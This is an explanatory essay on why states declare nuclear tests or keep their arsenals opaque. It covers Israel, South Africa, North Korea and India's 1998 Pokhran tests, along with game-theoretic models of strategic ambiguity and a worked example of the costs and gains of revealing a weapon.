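# Declared weapons tests and nuclear opacity: when states show a capability and when they hide it

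## What separates a declared weapons test from nuclear opacity?

A nuclear test is the deliberate explosion of a nuclear device for a purpose other than attack. The United States carried out the first in the New Mexico desert in July 1945, and other states followed. The CTBTO (2026), the Vienna organization setting up monitoring for a worldwide test ban, counts more than 2,000 tests in the five decades before 1996 and tests on only ten occasions since. India and Pakistan tested on four of those occasions, all in May 1998, and North Korea on the other six.

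The first five nuclear powers (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) all tested their weapons, and the rest of the world counted them as nuclear-armed from then on. Most experts believe Israel has a large and sophisticated arsenal, but its government has never acknowledged having nuclear weapons, and nobody has confirmed an Israeli test. South Africa built six bombs and disclosed them only after dismantling them.

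A *declared test* is a weapons test that the testing state itself announces. *Nuclear opacity*, in Hebrew *amimut*, means having nuclear weapons that others believe exist but the owner never acknowledges. Proving that a weapon works and admitting to having it are separate acts, so declared tests and opacity are not opposite ends of one scale. A state can do either act without the other. South Africa admitted to having built bombs it had never tested. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device and announced the explosion, but denied that the device was a weapon.

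### What a test is for

*Reasons for Nuclear Testing* (Fetter, 1992) lists the purposes governments and their advisers have given for tests: to show that they have a nuclear capability, to try out new designs, to maintain confidence in stored weapons, to make them safer, to measure what a blast does to military equipment and to dig canals. Unlike the other purposes, showing a capability produces knowledge for everyone else rather than for the state that tests, and it takes much less preparation. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *What Is Nuclear Testing?*, the US agency in charge of the warheads says it would need 24 to 36 months to prepare a test that yields useful data on an existing warhead, and up to five years for a new design. A simple explosion for "political purposes", such as a show of force, would take six to ten months. Such a test can presumably do without most of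 the instruments, because others only have to notice the blast.

Fetter writes that all of the five powers except the United States held their first tests as much to inform the world as to check their designs. He cites no documents for this, and since a first test serves both purposes, it is hard to know how much each one mattered. The case that tests serve as signals is stronger for recent decades. Ifri (2025), a French foreign-policy institute, says that tests and threats of testing have moved from technical development towards pressure and displays of power. The latest American episode fits that description. In October 2025, just before he met Xi Jinping, President Trump ordered nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries, and some experts took the order as an attempt to push China into arms talks. The Straits Times' *Top US official does not rule out resuming underground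 nuclear weapons tests* reported that in March 2026 his officials had still not decided what the tests would consist of.

### Why a simple bomb can do without one

The simplest bomb, the gun type, fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another so that together they exceed the critical mass, the amount that sustains an explosive chain reaction. Engineers can check nearly all of this without a nuclear explosion, for example by firing the gun with a dummy projectile. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima was the first gun-type bomb ever exploded, and it yielded about 13 kilotons. The National Academies' *Potential Impact of Foreign Testing*, an American scientific assessment of what a test ban would prevent, concludes that laboratory measurements would suffice for any nation of modest technical competence. South Africa's six bombs were also gun-type weapons.

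Plutonium needs a harder method, implosion, in which conventional explosives squeeze the core inward from all sides. The Americans tested this design in New Mexico about three weeks before Hiroshima. The National Academies think a skilled state could now reproduce the Nagasaki bomb without testing and with some confidence, though it could not be sure of the yield. A newcomer could hardly develop boosted and thermonuclear weapons without testing. These use fusion to get far more explosive power from the same material. So a state that gives up testing can still have a bomb, but probably a heavy one that few of its missiles can carry.

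The political scientist Hymans (2010), in *When Does a State Become a "Nuclear Weapon State"?*, is much less willing to take untested weapons on trust. In 1993 American intelligence judged it more likely than not that North Korea already had one or two bombs, because it believed the country had enough plutonium. When Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, was pressed in 2004 on whether the North Koreans had made weapons or only the material for them, he answered, "What's the difference?" North Korea's first test, in October 2006, showed that the difference matters. It yielded between 0.2 and 1 kiloton, the weakest first test in history. India's 1974 explosion had also disappointed, at perhaps 2 to 4 kilotons, and Indian scientists came to regard another test as technically necessary before the country fielded weapons. Both devices used plutonium and implosion,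 so little can be inferred from them about gun-type bombs, but they do suggest that the amount of plutonium a country has is a poor guide to how many bombs it has.

Fetter distinguishes reliability, which is how well a warhead actually performs, from confidence, which is the belief of the people responsible that it will perform. Deterrence, the prevention of an attack by the prospect of unacceptable consequences, depends on belief, above all the enemy's. But a government's own generals may also want evidence that a bomb works. Fetter wonders whether Iraq's military leaders would have trusted their physicists about an untested bomb or asked for a demonstration.

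### Secrecy, ambiguity, opacity, declaration

*Secrecy* means hiding that a weapon or programme exists at all. South Africa tried this and partly succeeded. *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Barletta and Ellington, 1999) dates the country's first device with a core of highly enriched uranium to November 1979 and its first deliverable device to 1982. The government admitted to neither until 24 March 1993, when President F. W. de Klerk told parliament about six bombs that his officials had already dismantled. But a Soviet satellite had found the test site in the Kalahari desert in 1977, and in 1992 Fetter listed South Africa among the countries that observers widely credited with a nuclear capability.

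*Ambiguity* leaves others unsure whether a weapon exists, and it can work whether or not one does. North Korea before its first test is a good example. In 2008 it handed over some 18,000 pages of technical records. Hymans cites reports that, according to these records, North Korea had removed no plutonium from its reactor before 1992. If so, the bombs that American estimates credited it with in the early 1990s did not exist. North Korea did claim to have weapons in February 2005, but without a test the claim did little to resolve the doubt.

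Under *opacity*, that doubt is gone, but the state still does not acknowledge its weapons. In an essay for the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that publishes declassified records, the historian Avner Cohen describes *amimut* as a combination of secrecy, ambiguity and taboo. The details stay secret, so estimates of Israel's arsenal range from fewer than 100 warheads to 200 or more. The taboo is against saying plainly that the weapons exist. Cohen explains in *Israel* (2008) that military censors let Israeli media mention the weapons only if they attribute the information to "foreign sources". Israel also went without a full-yield test, because earlier nuclear powers' first tests had served as public acknowledgement, and Prime Minister Levi Eshkol had pledged in the 1960s that Israel would not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons to the region. The United States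 joined in the silence under a 1969 understanding, and it still withholds nearly every document that would confirm it knows Israel is a nuclear state.

Scholars disagree about whether opacity is a general type or peculiar to one country. Cohen and Frankel (1990), in *Opaque nuclear proliferation*, treated Israel as the model for a second generation of nuclear states and put Pakistan and South Africa in the same group. Hymans objects that most of the other countries once thought to belong to that group clearly don't now, and Cohen himself later called Israel *sui generis*, one of a kind. Lessons about opacity therefore rest on roughly one long-lived case.

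India chose *declared possession proved by a test* in May 1998. Even this option overstates a state's capability at the time of the test. Hymans points out that India still needed at least a year of work before it could credibly say it had a usable nuclear force.

A state can test a nuclear weapon without declaring it. In September 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash of light near the southern tip of Africa, of the kind a nuclear explosion produces. South Africa denied any test, and there were also rumours of an Israeli test. A panel assembled by President Carter concluded that the signal was probably not nuclear, but the Central Intelligence Agency and several government laboratories disagreed. The United States now accuses China and Russia of secret underground tests, which both deny.

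### What the law forbade, and whom it bound

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the oldest of the relevant treaties, banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in space. It did not ban underground tests, and the nuclear powers continued them (Hall, 2026, *30 years later*).

Article IX of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) reserves the status of nuclear-weapon state for countries that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the first five countries to test. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. States that never joined have made no such promise, and the National Academies note that without a comprehensive test ban they could test underground without legal constraint. India, which has tested, and Israel, which apparently has not, therefore have the same position under the NPT. Both are outside the treaty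 and cannot join it as recognized nuclear-weapon states.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 would ban every nuclear explosion, including those that a government calls peaceful. It takes effect only when 44 named states with nuclear technology have ratified it, and nine have not. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed it. The United States, China and Israel have signed but not ratified it, and international law obliges such signatories not to undercut the treaty before it takes effect, so an Israeli test today would breach an obligation that India does not have.

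| State and weapon | Capability reached | Tested? | Announced? | Rule broken at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, nuclear | 1974 (first explosion); 1998 (weapons tests) | Yes, underground, in both years | Yes: as "peaceful" in 1974, as weapons in 1998 | No test-ban or non-proliferation treaty; India had signed neither the NPT nor the CTBT |
| India, anti-satellite missile | 2019 | Yes, on one of its own satellites | Yes, the same day | None; no treaty banned it |
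| North Korea, nuclear | 2006 (first test, very low yield) | Yes, six times up to 2017 | Yes | The NPT, if its withdrawal was invalid; from the second test on, also Security Council resolutions |
| Israel, nuclear | Between 1967 and 1973 | No confirmed test | Never | None; it has never joined the NPT |
| South Africa, nuclear | 1979 (first device with a highly enriched uranium core); 1982 (first deliverable bomb) | No, though it prepared a site | Yes, in 1993, after dismantling | None; it joined the NPT in July 1991 |

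North Korea is the hard case because other NPT members have never agreed on whether its withdrawal from the treaty was valid. It joined in 1985, gave notice of withdrawal in 1993, and suspended the notice one day before the required three months had run out. In January 2003 it announced that it was resuming the old notice and would be out the next day. If that withdrawal was invalid, North Korea was still bound not to have nuclear weapons when it first tested one in 2006. The later tests do not raise this question, because the Security Council responded to the first with a binding demand that there be no more.

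South Africa had essentially finished dismantling its weapons by June 1991, before it joined the NPT on 10 July. The uranium from the last bomb went back to the state atomic energy company only in September, but by then South Africa had no weapon for the treaty to forbid. If the 1979 flash was a South African or Israeli bomb, however, the test would have violated the 1963 treaty, which both countries had joined.

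India used a non-nuclear interceptor when it hit one of its own satellites in 2019. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to place nuclear weapons in orbit, but no treaty bans a state from hitting its own satellite with an ordinary interceptor.

### Who is watching

A government that breaks no treaty may still suffer for a test, depending largely on how other governments respond. Fetter argues that a wise government might tolerate a neighbour's bomb known only from intelligence reports, then find after a vivid test that its own public will not let it hold back. Allies and patrons may also impose penalties. In 1992 Fetter expected an Israeli test to bring economic boycotts and perhaps the loss of American aid. A comparative dissertation, *Opacity in an era of transparency*, ranks pressure from patron states alongside regional rivalry as a main constraint on how newer nuclear states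 present themselves, with domestic politics playing a smaller part in its three cases. Governments also treat their own publics very differently. Israel's censors prevent plain discussion of the country's nuclear weapons, while India's leaders announced their tests to the nation.

An explosion reaches all of these audiences at once because sensors around the world detect it. A government has more control over who hears a statement, and South Africa's 1978 strategy used that control. The government would first neither confirm nor deny that it had a nuclear capability. If the country came under threat, it would consider telling the United States or another major power in private. It would consider a public demonstration, perhaps an underground test, only if no help came.

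## What does a state gain and lose by revealing a weapon?

South Africa's leaders planned to reveal their bombs only when they needed outside help. That plan makes sense only if disclosure can bring a state something that secrecy can't, and if it has drawbacks serious enough to justify waiting. Political scientists and economists have tried to work out in general when a state gains more than it loses by disclosure. Many of them use formal models, partly because the historical record is a poor guide. Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu explain in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that most states conceal or exaggerate their military power, so the cases historians know about are a biased sample.

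### Influence against surprise

In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a Doomsday Machine that will destroy all life on earth if the United States attacks, but the machine deters no one because the Soviets haven't told anybody about it. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, use the story to introduce a harder problem. The Soviets could have announced their machine without making it less effective, but some modern capabilities, which Green and Long call clandestine, may stop working once the enemy learns about them. For example, an enemy that learns of a method for disabling its missiles through flaws in their electronics can fix the flaws.

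In the 1960s, the United States was very good at tracking Soviet ballistic missile submarines. American leaders kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would build quieter ones. Then a spy ring gave the secret away, the Soviets built quieter submarines, and the United States needed years to recover even part of its tracking ability.

A government gets no deterrence from a capability it keeps secret. If it claims to have the capability but offers no proof, a rival will probably not believe it. If it proves the claim with a demonstration, the rival may learn enough to develop a countermeasure, and the state can then lose both the military advantage and the deterrence. In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy defense secretary, described the Pentagon's approach: "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage." This leaves open which capabilities to reveal and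 which to conceal.

*Conceal or Reveal* (Green and Long 2020) argues that a state is more likely to reveal a capability if it is not unique, so that losing it would do limited harm, and if the adversary is unlikely to respond well. Green and Long's earlier essay illustrates both conditions. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence sources, the United States had an electronic-warfare programme called CANOPY WING, meant to interfere with Soviet command of its forces, including the nuclear ones. Nothing else could have done the same job, and the Soviets could have repaired the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily, so concealment was the obvious choice. In 1983, after the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration revealed a capability by releasing intercepted Soviet air-defence communications to show that Moscow was lying about the incident. The Americans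 had other ways of listening, and new codes and procedures would have been expensive for a Soviet air-defence bureaucracy that disliked change.

Earlier scholars had mostly concluded that states have little reason to show clandestine capabilities. The naval strategist Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, explains that they were thinking of crises and wars, when surprise is worth most. In a long peacetime rivalry, a government is also trying to impress allies, neutral countries and its own citizens, and it may never fight the battle it is saving the secret for. Holmes finds the argument compelling, and Green and Long support it with an extended study of American anti-submarine warfare in the Cold War, which they say confirms their predictions. But that is only one rivalry, and both sides studied each other closely for decades. A government that applies the conditions today has to predict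 how a rival's bureaucracy will react and may not know enough to do so.

Jensen and colleagues also see a case for revealing a secret capability in a crisis, whether as a substitute for military action, to make brinkmanship less dangerous, or to make up for weakness on the battlefield.

Allison and Herzog (2020), in *Correspondence*, a reply to Green and Long, raised the risk of technological diffusion, the spread of a technology to other states. Diffusion gives another state the weapon too, whereas a countermeasure makes the weapon less effective. The loss from diffusion is probably small for a state that tests a nuclear bomb now, since everyone has known since 1945 that such bombs are possible. It could be much larger for a technology that rivals did not know was feasible.

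Mahnken (2020) argues in *Selective Disclosure* that a government may want to provoke countermeasures, because a rival that spends money on them has less to spend on other things. The government could reveal a technology that has turned out to be a dead end, or an ageing weapon that it will soon retire. Mahnken even suggests that the United States hint at capabilities that may not exist. Like Green and Long, he considers how the adversary will respond when choosing what to reveal. He also considers how important the capability is to the rival and how quickly the revealing state can move on to its next weapon. He concedes that Americans understand China and Russia less well than they understood the Soviet Union late in the Cold War. He also wants more scepticism about Chinese and Russian weapons that look too good to be true, since those governments can use the same tactics.

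A government can also reveal only part of a capability. According to Green and Long, American officials in the 1980s let the Soviets learn that stealth aircraft worked but fed them false information about how they worked. The Central Intelligence Agency reported in 1988 that it had no evidence of a Soviet system for countering stealth. Holmes gives the example of a navy that lets everyone know it can hit ships from several hundred miles away but keeps the missile's technical data secret. He adds that total secrecy also makes a military less effective, because crews who never practise with a weapon under realistic conditions tend to use it badly.

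Countermeasures are a smaller problem with nuclear weapons, because knowing that a neighbour has a bomb does not disable it. An enemy could do more with details such as where the weapons are and how they would reach their targets, but a government can announce the bomb without revealing those. The main drawbacks of disclosure are sanctions, neighbours who build bombs of their own, and the danger that an enemy will attack before the arsenal is large enough to survive. A North Korean vice foreign minister once told visiting American scientists that the United States might act against his country if they reported that it had nuclear weapons.

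### Doubt as a substitute for the weapon

That remark appears in a footnote to *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008). The paper examines what happens when a weak state can decide both whether to build a weapon and whether to let anyone find out. In its two-player game, A is a big power that everyone knows to be armed, and B is a small power that starts without advanced weapons.

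A first sends B a message, which carries no penalty and doesn't commit A to anything. B then decides whether to invest in a weapon. The investment may fail, and only B learns the result. Next B either admits inspectors, who never make mistakes, or refuses them. Finally A decides whether to attack.

B does not know how much A would gain from an attack. A *dove* would lose by attacking, even if B had no weapon. A *hawk* wants to attack even if B is armed. An *opportunist* would attack an unarmed B but would rather leave an armed one alone, so only an opportunist cares what inspectors find. A is also uncertain about B, which is probably "normal" but has a small chance of being "crazy", meaning that it might share the weapon with terrorists. Unless A is a very firm dove, it would rather fight an armed, crazy B than let it keep the weapon.

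Baliga and Sjöström look for equilibria, combinations of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. In one equilibrium, *full disclosure*, A always finds out whether B is armed. Opportunists then attack whenever B is unarmed, so B always tries to arm. In another, *full ambiguity*, inspectors never get in. Opportunists have to allow for the possibility that B has the weapon, and the weaker ones decide not to risk an attack. This *deterrence by doubt* gives B some protection even without a weapon, so B has less reason to build one.

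In this equilibrium, an armed B keeps quiet even though showing the weapon would frighten off the opportunists. A would read voluntary disclosure as a sign that B is crazy, and might attack for that reason. Baliga and Sjöström argue that this inference is reasonable, because a crazy B values keeping its weapon more and so gains more from avoiding an attack.

The doubt also has to be justified. If B never armed, A would know it and attack, so a normal B must arm some of the time. It will mix arming and not arming only if both are equally good for it. Let k be the cost of the programme, σ the chance that it succeeds and γ the value of the weapon to B in a war. Under ambiguity, a normal B gains from arming if the probability of attack exceeds k/(σγ), so that probability must equal k/(σγ) when B arms only some of the time.

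Invented numbers help to show how large the effects can be. Suppose that A's gain from attacking an unarmed B is equally likely to lie anywhere between −4 and 4, and that fighting an armed B costs A an extra 6. Leaving an armed B in peace costs A 1 if B is normal and 7 if B is crazy, and there is one chance in five that B is crazy. The programme succeeds half of the time, and k/(σγ) is 0.45. An attack costs B a fifth more than the weapon is worth to it in a war. The model then gives these results:

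| | Full disclosure | Full ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a normal B tries to arm | 100% | 25% |
| Chance that B ends up armed | 50% | 20% |
| Chance that A attacks if B is armed | 2.5% | 45% |
| Chance that A attacks if B is unarmed | 50% | 45% |
| Overall chance of an attack | 26% | 45% |

Ambiguity cuts the chance of a new nuclear state from a half to a fifth. It also makes war more likely, mostly because A attacks an armed B that it would have left alone had it known about the weapon. Baliga and Sjöström call these attacks mistakes. With these numbers, every kind of A still prefers ambiguity, since it faces fewer weapons and starts only the wars it expects to gain from. A normal B does slightly worse than under disclosure. This fits the paper's general result that ambiguity can be good for the big power and bad for the small one that practises it, which is the reverse of how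 most people think about states that hide their programmes.

The result depends heavily on the cost of the weapon. If it is very expensive, B would not arm even with inspectors in the country, and the usual case for inspections holds. If it is cheap, B will probably arm whatever happens, and opportunists are better off knowing. Ambiguity helps every kind of A only when the cost is between these extremes.

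In that lower-cost range, A's opening message can matter. Opportunists who want information send a tough message, in effect a demand for inspections, and B responds by arming and showing what it has. Hawks and doves both send a conciliatory message, hoping B will stay unarmed, because doves want peace and hawks want an easy war. B can trust a conciliatory message only if hawks are fairly rare compared with doves.

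The model makes two simplifications that matter for real nuclear programmes. It assumes that inspectors miss nothing, and it leaves out prestige, the standing a state gains when others see that it has a capability. Baliga and Sjöström say they could add prestige, but only if it were not very important, because otherwise an armed B would reveal its weapon and the ambiguity would end.

### Does weakness invite attack?

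About 190 countries have joined the NPT and accepted inspections, which is hard to explain if ambiguity protects weak states so well. The political scientist Brett Benson and the economist Quan Wen took up this puzzle after working on the related question of why strong states sometimes pay weak ones to disarm.

In Benson and Wen (2010), *A Bargaining Model of Nuclear Weapons Development and Disarmament*, state A can attack state B, leave it alone or offer it something in return for verified disarmament. B is either "motivated", meaning it values the weapon for its own sake, or "normal", meaning it wants the weapon only in case of war. A can't tell which, and can't see whether B has armed. One result is a "nuclear security dilemma", in which even a normal B will arm if it expects an attack, and A attacks because it fears that B is armed and dangerous.

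State A pays state B to give up a weapon only when A can't predict whether B will arm. If A were certain to pay, B could collect the money without building a weapon. But if B were certain to have no weapon, A would have nothing to buy. The price must also be lower than both the cost of a war and the harm A expects from leaving B alone. Benson and Wen think this explains why the United States, which worried much more about a North Korean bomb than an Israeli one, offered North Korea reactors and oil in 1994 but never offered Israel such a deal.

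This suggested that ambiguity helped a state extract payments. *Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity* (Benson and Wen, 2012) tests this by adding a version of the game in which A can see whether B has armed. Payments were more likely with inspections, because A then knows what it is paying for. Benson and Wen conclude that an extortionist gains nothing from uncertainty that it would not also gain from inspections. States in the NPT do receive rewards. In 2010, the International Atomic Energy Agency spent $114 million on technical cooperation in fields such as health, farming and nuclear safety.

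Deterrence by doubt appears in Benson and Wen's model when A is moderately worried about B's weapon. With inspections, A would see B arm, take this as a sign that B is the motivated kind, and become more likely to attack. Fear of that attack could push even a normal B to arm. Without inspections, A holds back and a normal B stays unarmed. For everyone to prefer this outcome, the weapon also has to be worth its cost to B in a war and worth even more to B in peacetime. Benson and Wen suggest India before 1998 as a possible case. They divide the possible combinations of worry and motivation into six regions, and ambiguity makes war less likely than inspections do in only one of them. This does not prove that deterrence by doubt is rare among real states, because the six regions may not be equally common.

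The two pairs of researchers disagree mainly because they assign different motives to A. In Baliga and Sjöström's game, an opportunistic A gains by attacking an unarmed B, so proof that B is unarmed puts it in danger. In Benson and Wen's game, A gains nothing by attacking a B that it knows to be unarmed, so the same proof makes B safe. Which game is the better guide depends on the enemy's aims. A government whose neighbour wants its territory has good reason to keep inspectors out, but if the enemy cares only about the bomb, inspections are the better protection.

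### Iraq's bluff

Hummel (2015), in *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, models a country with two adversaries, one inclined to attack if the country is weak and the other inclined to attack first if it is building up its strength. Proof of either weakness or strength could therefore invite an attack. In the model, whether staying ambiguous is an equilibrium depends on how hawkish the adversaries are and how accurate their intelligence is.

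Iraq under Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s but no longer had them by the end of the decade. According to an American study that Baliga and Sjöström cite, Saddam told his inner circle that the weapons were gone, but rejected a suggestion to remove all doubt about this because he thought it would encourage his enemies to attack. Benson and Wen report that Saddam and his deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, later confirmed that they had wanted to deter Iran and discourage a Shiite uprising at home. Iraq's top commanders did not learn the truth until a few months before the American invasion of 2003. One of them, General Hamdani of the Republican Guard, coined the phrase "deterrence by doubt". David Kay, who led the American search for the weapons, thought that Saddam had wanted the benefits of having them without the drawbacks.

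The bluff may have worked on Iran, which did not attack, although nobody can show that doubt was the reason. It did not stop the United States, which attacked an unarmed country that it believed to be armed. Baliga and Sjöström's basic model produces a different mistake, in which A attacks an armed country that it would have left alone had it known. But they also briefly describe a "tough dove", a version of A that has no wish to attack an unarmed B but would attack an armed one, for fear of what B might do with the weapon. Ambiguity can't deter such an enemy, and it may bring on the war. People still argue over whether the weapons were the real reason for the invasion. If they were, convincing proof that Iraq had none would have been Saddam's best defence against the United States, but it would also have revealed to Iran the weakness he most wanted to hide from it.

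Benson and Wen call Iraq an "impure case" because it was a member of the NPT and let inspectors in while leaving doubt about what they would find. They think Saddam may have expected his cooperation to make an American attack less likely. Perhaps American officials decided that his evasions left them no better informed than if he had kept the inspectors out.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are made up for illustration. A state has a weapon, and its rival believes this with probability p. If the rival were certain, the weapon would be worth D = 100 to the state in deterrence. We assume for now that deterrence is proportional to p, so the state already gets pD while it keeps quiet. If it reveals the weapon, p rises to 1 and the state gains (1 − p)D. It also gains prestige, S = 5, and suffers penalties such as sanctions, C = 30. The loss to countermeasures, K, is 0 because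 knowing about the weapon does not help the rival stop it.

Gain from revealing = (1 − p)D + S − C − K = 100(1 − p) − 25

A state gains from revealing a weapon only if p, the rival's belief that the weapon exists, is below 0.75. At 0.75 the gain is zero. The state gains 45 if p is 0.3 but loses 15 if p is 0.9, because it then incurs the full penalty to remove a small remaining doubt.

The result changes if doubt alone is enough to deter the rival. Suppose the rival would gain 10 from attacking a state without the weapon and lose 90 from attacking one that has it. Attacking then makes sense only if p is below 0.1. At p = 0.3 doubt already deters this rival, so disclosure adds no deterrence and the state loses 25 instead of gaining the 45 given by the simple formula. Against a bolder rival, disclosure can be worth more than the formula gives. If the rival would gain 95 from attacking an unarmed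 state and lose only 5 from attacking an armed one, it will attack unless p is above 0.95. At p = 0.9 doubt does not deter it, and revealing the weapon gains the state 75. So the state needs to know how much risk its rival will accept as well as what its rival believes, and it may be wrong about either.

Changing the other quantities lets the same calculation account for the earlier arguments. Each case below starts from p = 0.3 and again assumes that deterrence grows in proportion to belief.

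| What changes | Calculation | Gain from revealing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70 + 5 − 30 | 45 |
| The rival can develop a countermeasure (K = 60) | 70 + 5 − 30 − 60 | −15 |
| Disclosure provokes a second adversary (C = 80) | 70 + 5 − 80 | −5 |
| The test goes badly, and p rises only to 0.6 | 30 + 5 − 30 | 5 |

The countermeasure row describes something like Green and Long's submarine tracking, and the row with the second adversary is a crude version of Hummel's problem. The last row matters especially for nuclear tests, because a test is an experiment as well as an announcement. North Korea's weak first explosion shows that a state can incur the full penalty and still leave its rival in doubt.

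If the rival is already certain, p is 1 and revealing the weapon adds no deterrence, so the formula shrinks to S − C − K. With the penalties at 30, the state should reveal its weapon only if it values the prestige at more than 30, six times the figure assumed here, or if it expects other governments to punish it less than they threaten to.

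## Why did India end its nuclear ambiguity in 1998?

On 11 May 1998 India exploded three nuclear devices at once beneath the Rajasthan desert, and on 13 May it exploded two more. Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee announced the first explosions within hours and soon declared India a nuclear weapon state. India had little need to prove that it could build a bomb, because it had exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and other governments took its capability for granted. By testing again, it also risked heavy penalties under American law.

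### From a "peaceful" explosion to a hidden arsenal

India's weapons programme began as a response to China, which defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested its first bomb in October 1964. *Toward Pokhran II* (Chakma, 2005) dates India's first project to build a nuclear explosive to November 1965. India refused to sign the NPT in 1968, and in May 1974 it exploded a plutonium device at Pokhran in Rajasthan, which the government called a "peaceful nuclear explosion".

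Few foreign governments accepted the description. Fair (2005) recounts how they responded in *Learning to Think the Unthinkable*. Countries that exported nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to keep civilian exports from being used in bombs, and the group published its guidelines in 1978. In 1977 the US Congress passed the Glenn Amendment, which required Washington to cut off aid to countries that acquired nuclear devices. No president could waive it without a new act of Congress. Because these rules came after the explosion, India suffered little for it at the time, but it knew that a second explosion would bring penalties.

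After its 1974 test, India built nuclear weapons without admitting it. According to Kampani (1998), in *From Existential to Minimum Deterrence*, the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, the main government nuclear laboratory, began making more plutonium cores soon after the test. The device tested in 1974 was useless as a weapon because it took about two years to assemble and only a transport aircraft could have carried it. In 1988 Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi authorized usable weapons. Engineers made the devices smaller and sturdier and added arming and safety systems, and by 1989 the air force had adapted aircraft to drop them. By 1990 India had a small secret arsenal. Civilians kept custody of it and apparently did not tell the armed forces how many weapons there were.

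Indian officials and journalists disclosed most of these details after the 1998 tests. Kampani concedes that the new government may have been trying to show that it had merely continued its predecessors' policy, though he thinks intelligence leaks and other sources support the story.

Foreign analysts at the time mostly believed that India had the parts for a bomb and could assemble them in days, weeks or months, but had no finished weapons. Kampani thinks India's position was closer to the opacity that Cohen and Frankel had described, since India had a few real weapons but no formal doctrine or open deployment. But ambiguity is probably the better word for what outsiders saw, because they underestimated how far India had gone, whereas they had largely worked out the secret of Israel, the model for opacity.

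### The tests that India called off

Indian scientists wanted more tests because they knew the 1974 explosion had been less successful than the government claimed. In late 1982 or early 1983, the heads of the nuclear laboratory and the defence research organization asked Indira Gandhi for permission to test. She gave it, then withdrew it within 24 hours. Nobody involved has explained why. Some analysts guess she feared American retaliation at a time when India depended on foreign aid and loans. Fair found no evidence that Washington knew about her decision.

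India's preparations for a test in 1995 are better documented. Prime Minister P. V. Narasimha Rao of the Congress party was heading into an election against the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), a Hindu nationalist party that wanted India to have nuclear weapons openly. American satellites detected unusual activity at the Pokhran test site, and diplomats began pressing Rao to stop. On 15 December the *New York Times* published the story. The State Department had feared a leak because it thought publicity would make it harder for Rao to back down. Rao made no promises when President Clinton telephoned him soon afterwards, but his foreign minister denied that India had ever intended a test. American officials took the denial as a real decision to stop, since a test soon after it would have badly damaged the government's credibility.

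Vajpayee approved a nuclear test almost as soon as the BJP first took office, in May 1996. Scientists put at least one nuclear device down a shaft, which American intelligence missed even though it had noticed other activity at the site. But Vajpayee had not yet won a vote of confidence, and he withdrew permission because he did not want to leave a successor to deal with the consequences. His government fell after less than two weeks. (Kampani and Chakma date this episode to March 1996, but the election took place in April and May.) In October 1997 the scientists reportedly had devices ready again, but Prime Minister I. K. Gujral refused to let them test. He wanted to raise India's international standing and thought that a test would lower it.

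The BJP returned to power on 19 March 1998. Within days, Vajpayee met senior scientists and gave permission on condition that he won his vote of confidence, which he did on 28 March. He took the final decision on 8 April. The first explosions followed 33 days later, close to the 30 days that Kampani says the scientists had needed to prepare in 1996.

This time India hid the work. The teams at Pokhran timed their activities for the hours when no American satellite was watching, and the site had been so busy for years that a small increase was hard to spot. Indian politicians also reassured the Americans. When Clinton's envoy, Bill Richardson, asked for restraint in April, Vajpayee told him not to worry. Vajpayee had just appointed a task force for a strategic review, and American officials assumed that he would do nothing until it had finished. Chakma writes that the government tested on the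 task force's recommendation, but according to Fair's dates, Vajpayee decided to test two days before he appointed it.

| Episode | Prime minister | What Washington knew beforehand | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982–83 | Indira Gandhi | Apparently nothing | She withdrew permission within 24 hours |
| December 1995 | Rao | Satellites had detected the preparations | He gave up the test under American pressure |
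| May 1996 | Vajpayee | Activity at the site, but not the device in the shaft | He withdrew permission before losing power |
| October 1997 | Gujral | Unclear | He refused permission |
| May 1998 | Vajpayee | Nothing in time to act | India tested |

India had to keep its preparations secret so that it could carry out the tests and then announce them. In 1995 Washington learned of the preparations early enough to try to stop them with threats and persuasion. In 1998 it could only punish India after the tests, when India already had the data and the publicity.

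Any explanation of the 1998 tests also has to account for the four occasions on which India stopped short.

### The threat from China and Pakistan

Vajpayee gave his reasons for the tests in a letter to Clinton dated 12 May, which the *New York Times* printed the next day. An extract appears in the Parliament of Australia's *India's tests*, part of a Senate inquiry. Vajpayee wrote of "an overt nuclear weapon state on our borders", meaning China, that had attacked India in 1962. He said China had helped another neighbour, meaning Pakistan, become a covert nuclear state. He also accused Pakistan of three acts of aggression in fifty years and of sponsoring terrorism in Punjab and Kashmir.

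Chakma takes this explanation seriously. In 1987 Pakistan's leading nuclear scientist, A. Q. Khan, told an Indian journalist that his country had the bomb and would use it if its existence were threatened. The collapse of the Soviet Union deprived India of its main arms supplier and of a counterweight to China. In 1993 American intelligence concluded that China had supplied Pakistan with M-11 missiles or parts for them. On 6 April 1998 Pakistan tested the Ghauri, a missile with a range of about 1,500 kilometres, and two days later Vajpayee decided to test.

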